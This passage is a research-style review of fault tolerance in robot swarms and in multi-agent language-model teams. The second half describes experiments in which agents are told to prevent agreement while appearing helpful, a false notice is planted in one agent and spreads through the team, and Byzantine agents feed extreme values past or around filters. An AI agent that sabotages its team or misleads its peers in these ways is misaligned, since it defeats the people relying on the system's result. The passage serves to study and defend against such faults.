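Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, experimented with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot turns away from neighbours that come too close. If it hasn't needed to do this for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the robots around it, which it detects by their flashing infrared lights. It can tell whether the beacon is shining on it, but not where the beacon is. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade. Because the lit robots are at the front, the group moves towards the beacon, at about 12 centimetres a minute. The group needs at least five robots to move this way.

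The researchers considered three types of failure. A robot that fails completely becomes an obstacle. One that loses its infrared sensors may wander off. One that loses only its motors stands still with its lights flashing, so the others keep turning back towards it. The group escapes only if its movement towards the beacon overcomes this attraction. Over ten runs for each condition, the researchers measured how long the rest of the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind.

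| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| No slowdown (for comparison) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose their motors | 1,279 seconds |

With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and in those six it left up to three working robots behind with the failed ones.

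To test whether having more robots to spare makes a larger swarm more reliable, Bjerknes and Winfield used a k-out-of-N model, in which a group of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. A robot is still working after time t with probability w = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before failure. The group's reliability is the probability that at least k robots are working, which is the sum of C(N, i) × wⁱ × (1 − w)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They took M to be eight hours, based on another team's two-year record of 13 robots, and set k at 90% of N because ten robots always coped with one motor failure but not with two.

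The relevant time t is how long the swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot. The swarm's width grows with the square root of N and its speed falls with the square root of N, so twice as many robots take twice as long. The measured time for ten robots is 879 seconds, so 40 robots would need almost an hour. In that time each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, so 4.6 fail on average, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. Under the model, a swarm of 40 is about 50% reliable, compared with about 97% for ten robots. If the mean time before failure were 24 hours instead of 8, swarms of up to 70 robots would be at least 90% reliable, compared with up to 20 now.

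These figures are rough because the 90% requirement comes from experiments with only ten robots and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. The model also applies only to tasks that need a minimum number of robots working together. Bjerknes and Winfield still showed that swarms are not robust by default, since one counterexample is enough. They suggested that robots should detect and isolate failed neighbours, much as an immune system does.

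*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found similar exceptions in swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots, with sensor and motor faults in 20% to 60% of them. The swarms coped unless too few robots still worked or the working robots depended on a failed one. Robots that got stuck in corridors blocked the rest, while some that failed outside the corridors helped by reducing traffic.

### A thousand robots forming a shape

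In 2014, a team at Harvard University programmed 1,024 robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into a chosen shape. A Kilobot is about three centimetres across and moves using vibrating motors. It can exchange messages with robots up to ten centimetres away and estimate their distance but not their direction.

Every robot in the crowd had the same program and a picture of the shape. A person placed four specially programmed "seed" robots next to the tightly packed crowd to mark where the shape should begin. The others then followed these steps:

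1. Each robot works out how many message hops separate it from a seed.
2. Robots on the outer edge of the crowd set off at random times and follow the edge until they reach the seeds.
3. A moving robot calculates its position from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already know theirs.
4. Once inside the shape, it stops when it is about to leave again or when it is next to a stopped robot with the same hop count.

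The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours and without human help. In a separate test of consistency, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times.

With so many robots running for so long, rare faults were bound to happen. A robot with a dead motor could block all those behind it. If other robots pushed one out of place, it would broadcast the wrong position, and its neighbours would use that to calculate their own. Slow robots caused traffic jams, and collisions gave the waiting crowd jagged edges, neither of which idealised models had predicted. Such gaps between models and hardware are one reason to combine several kinds of evidence, as *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does for a cloakroom swarm.

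A Kilobot cannot sense by itself that it is stuck or has been pushed, but it can tell from its distance to its neighbours, which fails to change when it should or changes when it should not. A stuck robot could then restart its motors or tell others to go around it, and a pushed robot could recalculate its position. The designers also specified only the outline of the shape, not each robot's place in it, so small errors did not stop the assembly. The finished shapes were slightly warped and had small gaps.

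The experiment shows that a very large group without a leader can finish a job despite many unplanned faults. To achieve this tolerance, the designers had to add the neighbour checks, which they considered essential. Like Dijkstra's self-stabilising rings, the swarm also needed a few members with a special role. Some robots sent wrong positions, but none did so to mislead the others.

### Robots that report false data

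Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested swarms in which some robots sent misleading reports. They placed 24 e-puck robots with added computers on a floor of black and white tiles and had the group estimate what share of the tiles was white. The correct answer was 25%, but up to nine Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

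The robots stored their reports on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and a majority must agree on. A program on the blockchain combined the reports into a group estimate and charged each robot a deposit of 40 tokens per report. After the first round, it rejected reports too far from the current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose reports it accepted got their deposits back, plus an equal share of the deposits the others lost. If the program rejected three reports out of 16, for example, the other 13 robots would each gain about nine tokens. Every robot also received a small allowance at increasing intervals, so that all of them could take part at the start. The Byzantine robots gradually ran out of tokens and could no longer report.

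Even with nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, both in five runs with real robots and in 20 simulations. A plain average of 15 correct reports and nine zeros would be off by 9.4 points. The filtering had drawbacks. The more Byzantine robots there were, the longer the group took to settle on an estimate. In one long simulation, two working robots that sent inaccurate estimates early on earned far fewer tokens than the other working robots, and so could report less often.

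This method can fail because it compares each report with the group's estimate, which may itself be wrong. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in simulation. The program rejected reports more than 10 percentage points from the estimate, a tighter limit than the 20 points that Strobel and colleagues describe. When half of an eight-robot swarm was Byzantine from the start, the estimate fell so low that the program rejected correct reports from newcomers. Byzantine robots could also lower the estimate towards zero without being rejected by always reporting 9 points below its current value. A looser limit would admit more correct reports, but would also let Byzantine robots shift the estimate more.

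Their alternative is to have the robots vote on which members stay. This matters in an open swarm, where robots can join during the task, because an attacker can keep sending new ones. Each robot lists the members it suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers cannot vote until they contribute a minimum number of valid reports, which the researchers set at one or ten.

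In one simulated test, Byzantine newcomers kept joining a swarm of 12 working robots, and two more arrived for every robot removed. When newcomers could vote after one valid report, they removed working robots, and at times the swarm was entirely Byzantine. When newcomers needed ten valid reports to vote, the Byzantine share still rose as high as 80%, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding newcomers. The votes also removed some working robots by mistake.

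The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with eight real robots, and the numbers rose and fell much as in the simulations. But they ran each of the four settings only once, so the test shows that the method can run on real robots but doesn't show how reliably it works. The physical test was also smaller than the earlier one, which used 24 robots, so the main advance since 2023 is studying a group that attackers can join rather than a fixed one.

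### Leaders that can be replaced

Another approach is to let the robots choose a temporary leader and replace it if it fails. Mathews and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with ten robotic units in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*. The units could join into a larger robot controlled by one "brain" unit, split apart again, and remove or replace faulty units, including the brain.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to flying and wheeled robots that are not physically attached. Each robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two groups meet, they can merge, and one brain gives up its role. Sensor information then passes up the hierarchy from neighbour to neighbour, and instructions pass down. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same plan and goals.

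The researchers tested missions with up to 12 real robots and showed that a group could replace a failed brain. In five further trials, they shut down real robots without replacing them. The group could continue as long as at least one flying and one wheeled robot still worked, although losing a flying robot cut off some of the wheeled robots below it. In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had either a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of failing. In all 100 trials, the remaining robots that could still move and connect regrouped and continued. The swarm also recovered every time from a 30-second swarm-wide loss of vision or communication, leaving at most three robots behind.

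Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed the planned hierarchy in time, but about 20% of attempts with 220 to 250 robots did not. The tests covered only robots that shut down and temporary losses of sensing or communication. The group can replace a brain robot that shuts down, but this does not protect it from a brain robot that keeps running and sends bad instructions.

Robots can also take over each other's roles. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), after some robots failed during a search-and-rescue task, the swarm redistributed the jobs of searching, relaying messages and responding. The paper describes its fault tests as representative examples, not a worst-case guarantee.

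### What carries over to language-model agents

The e-puck result has a close parallel in software. If one of the online shop's agents crashes completely, the others can notice that it has stopped responding and give its task to another agent. If it gets stuck but keeps reporting that the fix is nearly ready, they may wait indefinitely. The other agents should check whether it is making progress, not just whether it responds. A waiting period before new agents can vote may also be useful, because software agents are much cheaper to create than robots, and an attacker could create hundreds.

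The numbers from the 40-robot swarm do not apply to a team of language-model agents. They depend on the swarm's width and slow speed, and the team has neither. They also depend on failures being independent, which is a reasonable assumption for motors but not for copies of one language model, because the copies share the same weights, the values learned in training that determine their output.

Winfield and Nembrini separate random errors, which come from faulty components, from systematic errors, which come from the design. Spare robots help with random errors, but robots that run the same program can share a systematic error. Most of these experiments tested faults in individual robots. If agents built on one model shared an error, the only agent that was right could lose its deposit in the token economy, because its report would be the outlier.

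The Kilobots' neighbour checks worked because the measured distances did not depend on the faulty robot's calculations. A second copy of a language model that only rereads the first copy's fix has no such independent evidence. Running the fixed code and checking whether it charges a test customer twice would provide it.

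## Experiments that inject faults into teams of language-model agents

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers run the same tasks with and without a deliberate fault and compare the success rates. They need the runs without the fault because a team of language-model agents fails some tasks even when nobody interferes with it.

Comparing clean and faulted runs is fair only if the fault is the only difference between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore passed the messages in clean runs through the same fault-injecting software, set to change nothing. They also checked that each fault reached its target, and excluded 318 of the 16,200 faulted runs in their main experiment because the fault did not. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records clean and faulted runs in the same format so that a researcher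 can line them up step by step. The tool can also be used for routine testing.

Chance is harder to rule out, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by comparing fault-free runs with one another. The variation was negligible for some models and substantial for others, and only changes larger than it count as effects of the fault.

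### One faulty agent at a time

Huang and colleagues tested six published systems, two for each of three structures, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2024 that were several generations old by late 2026. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to judge. In each run of the main experiment that included a fault, one agent made errors and the others had no warning.

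The table shows how teams of GPT-3.5 agents scored on the programming problems when the researchers put errors into a fifth of the lines in every message from the faulty agent.

| System | Structure | Faulty agent | Agent with the final say | Clean score | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 |
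| Camel | Flat | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 29.3 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, both models and both ways of causing errors, the chains lost 23.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the flat systems 10.5 and the hierarchical systems 5.5. These are differences in score, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Relative to scores of about 60 without injected errors, the losses are roughly 39%, 17% and 9%. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of error. With a third model, Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems also lost the least, but the flat systems did worse than the chains when the researchers altered messages.

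Scores fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic and about 5 each in translation and judging answers. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one clumsy phrase still scores well.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. That describes MAD, where a judge hears two debaters, but it seems to fit AgentVerse less well. In the table, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, the same as MetaGPT, which is a chain, while MAD lost only 8.5. Much of the hierarchical advantage in programming therefore comes from MAD. Self-collaboration and SPP handle only programming, so for the other three tasks the chain result comes from MetaGPT alone and the flat result from Camel alone, which is a team of two.

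The faulty agent in the main experiment was also always a worker and never had the final say. In further tests, faults in agents that hand out work did more damage. A faulty product manager cut MetaGPT's programming score to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty coder. In AgentVerse, rewriting the instructions of a solver and a critic lowered the arithmetic score to 14, while rewriting those of a solver and a planner lowered it to 2. The main result therefore covers only faulty workers, and a hierarchy may be much less resilient to a faulty manager.

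### Two repairs, and errors that helped

Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs on the weaker structures. The "Challenger" is an extra instruction that tells every agent to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an additional agent that reads all messages and corrects them before delivery.

Self-collaboration's programming score with GPT-3.5 fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when the researchers rewrote the coder's instructions. Two repairs, the Challenger and the Inspector, raised the score to 70.7 and 74.4 respectively. Together they raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When the researchers altered the coder's messages instead, the two repairs together raised the score from 40.9 to 73.8.

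The Challenger adds a few lines of instructions to a chain without adding agents or links, and it reduced the loss from 33 points to 5.5. Much of a chain's weakness in these experiments may therefore come from agents not being told to check anything, rather than from its structure. The Inspector does change the structure, because it adds a central check on every message. The tests did not cover a faulty Inspector.

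Checks work best when they do not rely on a language model's reading. Self-collaboration uses a compiler to check whether its code runs, and syntax errors lowered its score by less than a point, while logic errors lowered it by 35. A false comment could mislead agents that only read the code. Huang and colleagues give an example in which agents noticed a bug but accepted the same code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected, and they report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

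Some systems performed better with injected errors than without them. MAD improved by up to 12.1% at judging answers with GPT-3.5, and by up to 4.2% at programming with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious error can prompt agents to recheck their work and find older mistakes too. In one Camel run, the researchers added an error to an agent's Fibonacci function that already contained one. The other agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an error can interrupt a debate in which copies of one model keep repeating themselves. These explanations rest on individual conversations, and the judging task had only 80 items, so the gains may partly reflect chance.

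### Lost, partial and corrupted messages

Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into the messages between agents, not into the agents themselves. Their 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents used three models current in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In more than 29,000 runs, messages went missing, arrived late, were out of date, or had part of their content removed or changed. The flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the chains and 3.2% for the hierarchical teams.

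The gap depended heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six main fault conditions affected the handover of evidence, the only stage where the flat teams' extra route to the deciding agent can help. The sixth affected the earlier request to the worker. The flat teams' success rate exceeded that of either other structure by about 66.5 percentage points when the handover message was missing and by about 42 points when it was corrupt. For faults at earlier stages, the difference was under one point.

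The website administration tasks show the pattern most clearly. These are the success rates with DeepSeek when one message went missing:

| Structure | Request to the worker | Observation from the website | Evidence for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Agents could often recover from early losses here because they kept requesting new pages from the website. They had no such opportunity in the forum, software and office tasks, where every team failed when a request or an observation went missing. The scoring also partly explains the zeros in the last column. For tasks that depend on evidence, a run counted as a success only if the expected evidence had arrived, so a chain that lost its only copy was unlikely to pass.

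The extra route reduced silent failures much less than failures overall. In the runs with complete records, 94.6% of chain runs failed, compared with 32.1% of flat runs. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% of chain runs to 16.6% of flat runs, so they made up more than half of the failures in flat teams. Partial messages caused about 70% of all silent failures.

The most harmful type of fault depends on the task. In flat teams, corrupted evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Partial messages caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software repairs to fail. A team that withstands one kind of damaged message may therefore have no protection against another.

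Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the structure with changing the model, using 1,408 faulted cases that they had run in every combination. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes mostly rescued different runs. No model can read a message that never arrived, but a better model might help far more with faults inside the agents, such as bad reasoning.

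Repairs also had to match the fault. In a separate test with 106 failures, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9%, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap between the two.

### Errors that nobody injected

Kim and colleagues, who first posted their study in December 2025, used nine models that were current that year and measured the effects of ordinary mistakes rather than injected faults. They reported error amplification of 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for teams under an orchestrator, 5.1 for a hybrid of orchestrator and peers, 7.8 for peers, and 17.2 for independent agents.

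These figures estimate extra work, not wrong answers, and each structure has a single value, which the researchers applied to every benchmark. Peers amplified errors nearly twice as much as orchestrated teams but finished slightly more tasks. Peers had the highest average success rate at 47.7%, followed by single agents at 46.6%, teams under an orchestrator at 46.3%, hybrids at 45.2% and independent agents at 37.0%.

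Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success from the language model's capability, the task and measures of coordination. On held-out data, it explained 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A version using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added little. Error amplification had no detectable effect after accounting for the other measures. The statistical model was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases.

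The kind of task affected scores far more than whether a team used an orchestrator or worked as peers. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, orchestrated teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, and peer teams scored 74.5% higher. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, orchestrated teams scored 50.3% lower than a single agent, and peer teams scored 41.5% lower.

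### Random failures and a vote

A different group, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied agents that fail at random. The agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers and revise their own over three rounds, then take a majority vote. In every round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is the average accuracy over all error rates divided by the clean accuracy:

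R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

The researchers estimate resilience from a team's accuracy at six error rates between 0 and 1. A team with accuracies of 80%, 78%, 72%, 60%, 40% and 10% at those rates would have a resilience of about 0.74. Because the formula divides by accuracy without injected errors, a mediocre team whose accuracy declines slowly can score higher than an excellent one whose accuracy declines faster.

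In tests with 30 random graphs on a chess task, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. The group then trained a language model to design graphs with a fixed number of agents and links. For ten agents and ten links, it produced a decentralised graph that gave every agent the same number of links. This team reached a resilience of 0.813 on mathematics problems. A rival method that tended to build hubs reached only 0.490, but it also left some agents unconnected and did not improve their instructions. Another rival, which used a random graph with improved instructions, reached 0.785, so the instructions may have contributed more than the graph on this task. The instructions for the 0.813 team told agents to watch for misleading answers from their neighbours, much like Huang and colleagues' Challenger.

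Random answers are also an easy fault for a vote to handle. They seldom match each other, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents instead made plausible mistakes designed to escape notice.

### Why the rankings disagree

Hierarchical teams performed best in one study and worst in another, while flat or decentralised teams performed best in two and about as well as orchestrated ones in a third. These results conflict partly because the studies use the same names for different structures. The judge in MAD hears two agents on the same question, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team hears only one worker. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes a related point about trees of agents, whose branches usually do different parts of the job. If three workers each succeed 90% of the time, they complete a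 three-part job only 73% of the time, because all three have to succeed. If each did the whole job independently with the same success rate, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

This suggests a single explanation for most of the results: a team tolerates a fault when the deciding agent also receives the same evidence by a second path that the fault has not affected.

| Team | Fault | What else reaches the decision | Result |
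|---|---|---|---|
| MAD, in Huang and colleagues | Errors from one debater | The other debater's answer | Loses 8.5 points in programming |
| Self-collaboration, in Huang and colleagues | Errors from the coder | No second version of the code | Loses 35.3 points in programming |
| Flat, in Zhou and colleagues | Missing evidence | A copy by the direct route | Succeeds about 66.5 points more often than the chain |
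| Hierarchical, in Zhou and colleagues | Missing evidence | Nothing | Does no better than the chain |
| Voting teams, in *ResMAS* | Random answers | The other agents' answers | More resilient with more agents and links |
| Independent, in Kim and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes | The other agents' answers, joined without comparison | 37.0% success, against 46.6% for one agent |

Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They corrupted evidence in chains and flat teams, let both check the evidence and request it again, and varied how many paths the fault reached. When the fault hit only the first handover, both structures succeeded in all 18 runs. When it also hit the replacement message, the chain failed in all 18 runs, while the flat team, which had an extra route, succeeded in all 18. When it hit every path, both failed in every run. The samples are small, but within each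 structure only the fault's reach changed.

The last row of the table shows that a second path is not enough by itself. The independent agents had redundancy, but the final step did not use it.

### What a second path leaves open

An agent can also follow a bad colleague despite having good evidence of its own. Chataigner and colleagues had five agents classify people, for example by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and showed every agent the person's details. They replaced some agents' answers with a decision based only on the person's sex, along with a sexist justification. In a chain using the model Qwen3-8B, the next agent changed its decision in 25% of cases when the researchers replaced the first answer, and in 32% when they replaced the second.

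Agents that heard from three or four others were much steadier. With the same model, their decisions changed little until the researchers replaced four of the five answers. The other opinions may have protected them, or it may have helped that each agent made its own decision before reading anyone else's. The experiment does not separate these two effects. It also measures how often decisions changed, which does not show how often they were wrong.

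Extra links between agents can spread errors as well as evidence. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In two systems where agents broadcast to one another, the error spread through the team within three steps. In five of the six systems tested, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice. Chataigner and colleagues' agents could check a biased answer against the person's details, but a claim that a data source has moved is harder to judge without looking at the source. Hearing the claim from four other agents may make it more convincing.

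Adding links therefore has two opposite effects, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) asks mathematically when a given number of agents can be connected so that the network is reliable in normal use and errors still die out. Huang and colleagues' small comparison of two graphs does not settle this question. With four agents on GPT-3.5, a star with one leader lost 6 and 8 points on the arithmetic questions under the two kinds of fault. A team in which everyone exchanged answers had more links but lost 8 and 12 points. There were only 50 questions, so the teams differed by one question under the first kind of fault and two under the second.

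Evidence can also get lost where communication paths meet. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked pieces of information through teams running GPT-4.1 mini. Between 96% and 100% of the pieces survived when agents could message each other directly, 78% in a branching tree, and 50% in a graph where several paths converged. If the shop's reviewer gets the test results only through a colleague who condenses three reports into one paragraph, the line about payments may disappear even though it was sent by two routes.

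A second path also has to be separate from the first, beginning at the source. Zhou and colleagues found that a fresh reading from the source helped, while forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence changed nothing.

Adding more paths does not help if the agent they lead to is faulty. In the two star-shaped systems that Xie and colleagues tested, a false notice planted in the hub reached 100% of each system. A notice planted in a worker reached 9.7% of one system and 15.9% of the other, because the hub usually did not pass it on.

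## Experiments on agreement when some agents are faulty

A group that uses ordinary messages can reach agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty and the rest follow a suitable procedure. Language-model agents usually get a written request to agree instead of such a procedure. Researchers have tested how well these requests work, mostly with small models and simple games.

### Agreeing on a number

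In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one. No number was worth more than any other. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

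The first 600 games had no faulty agents and were played in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Of these, 41.6% succeeded. The agents used two small open models from 2025. Games with the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The task is trivial for ordinary code. If every agent announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest number it had seen, a group of any size would agree in two rounds.

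Merely warning agents that some might be Byzantine made them less likely to agree. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games when their instructions presented everyone as cooperative, but in only 59.1% when the instructions warned that Byzantine agents might be present. The warned groups also took about twice as long to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran 25 games for each number. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing helpful. They had to send the same message to everyone, so the test excluded the conflicting messages that make the Byzantine generals problem hard. Even so, a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse.

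Nearly all the failures were stalls, in which time ran out before the group agreed, and few were invalid results. A stall is easier to handle than an invalid result because software can detect the missed deadline and fall back on another method. But the rules of the game also made stalling easy. If the Byzantine agents always vote to continue, a group with one of them needs six of its eight honest agents to vote to stop, and a group with three or four needs all eight. One line of the honest agents' instructions also required all agents to propose the same number, which a single Byzantine agent can prevent, although another line required this only of the honest agents.

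### Stronger models, and networks that still defeat them

Larger models had already done better on an easier task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two arbitrary options. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and made a new one. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed the formula

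P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, and an agent with β = 3.5 does so about 80% of the time.

Even when the rest of the group is unanimous, an agent disagrees with a probability of about e^(−2β) each time it chooses. A group of N agents therefore reaches full agreement easily only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2, which is 3.5 for a thousand agents. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement is easier with two options than with 51, and changing one agent at a time prevents two agents from deferring to each other and swapping answers.

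A newer model also reaches agreement more often when agents have different preferences. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Each agent would earn 20 pence if everyone settled on its preferred colour, 15 pence if everyone settled on the other, and nothing if anyone disagreed. Six older open models reached agreement in 7.6% of games, compared with 71% for ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a 2026 model, although the researchers tested it under fewer conditions. The newer model was much more likely to give up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours had chosen the other.

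That readiness did not help in every network. In a network of nine tight groups of four, ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in none of 30 games without messages and in 18 of 30 when neighbours could exchange them. In the other two networks, it succeeded in at least 23 of 30 games. An agent that follows its neighbours will stay with its own small group even if the next group has chosen the other colour. LeBlanc and colleagues' two groups of four similarly never changed their values. So the low success rates in the number game probably understate what current models can do, but even a better model needs a suitable network.

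Agreement also doesn't show that a group is right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that with four of the eight models tested, the populations confidently adopted false claims.

### Filtering the numbers first

Anand and Pappas tried to repair the number game by discarding extreme values, as the averaging methods do. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added Byzantine agents that pushed the numbers towards the top or bottom of the range. Each agent saw only the numbers from the previous round. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end, whichever number it was. With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones.

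The filter was ordinary code that removed the B lowest and B highest proposals before an agent saw them, where B was the number of Byzantine agents. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed when every agent could receive messages from every other, with ten runs for each figure. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No Byzantine agents | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
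|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With six Byzantine agents and no filter, every run failed, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of Byzantine agents. When it discarded six numbers at each end, the group agreed in all ten runs with zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Without the filter, the rates were 60%, 30% and 20%. The improvement with no Byzantine agents suggests that the filter does more than block attackers. Discarding twelve of about fifteen numbers leaves each agent with only two or three from the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about.

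These results do not guarantee that the filter will work. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. The theorem behind the filter assumes that each agent combines the remaining numbers by a fixed rule, but in these experiments the language model still chose the next number. The Byzantine agents also proposed extreme numbers, which are easy to filter out. This is probably why the filter kept working even beyond the classical limit. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it.

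The filter made little difference in a second network, in which some pairs of agents had no link. Anand and Pappas checked every way of dividing this network and found that it met the theoretical condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Up to that number, the agents usually agreed without the filter, and did at least as well with it. They attribute this to the network's dense links, which already gave the honest majority a lot of protection. But unfiltered agents often failed in the complete network, which is even denser. Agents in the second network had fewer numbers to process, which may be easier for a small model, though the experiment did not test this.

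### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a result that seems to break the bound of at most two traitors in a group of seven. In their first experiment, seven agents, six of which counted as malicious, answered ten school arithmetic problems. When all the agents could exchange answers, the group got nine problems right.

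The six "malicious" agents, however, had the same instructions as the honest agent, to be helpful and solve the problem, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini. Before the exchange, 62.9% of the seven agents' answers were correct. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 57% of the time.

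Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent has a confidence score between 0 and 1 and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one version, agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the numbers inside the model as it writes its answer. This classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, was 84% to 95% accurate on test questions in arithmetic and safety.

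In a harder test of the version with the classifier, one agent ran Llama 3.1 and six ran Llama 3, on questions chosen because Llama 3.1 did well on them and Llama 3 did badly. Only one of the seven agents was right at the start, but the system selected the correct answer every time in all seven network layouts. Stated confidence was much less reliable, leading to the right result only 20% to 40% of the time on ten questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

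These results do not contradict the bound, because the task is different. In the generals' problem, a lieutenant has to rely on others' reports to learn whether the commander sent "attack" or "retreat", whereas an agent that can solve an arithmetic problem alone can ignore any number of wrong answers from other agents. The bound also allows faulty members to do anything, including lie about their confidence, while these agents all followed the procedure. And when only one agent is honest, it has no other honest agent to agree with. When the seven agents formed a chain, only three of them ended up with the right answer, and the perfect score came from the final selection step, which was never faulty.

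The experiment does show that a reliable signal of who is right can correct a group in which most members are wrong. The classifier provides such a signal only if the system's operator can read the internals of every agent's model, which rules out agents that belong to someone else.

### An agent that lies about its confidence

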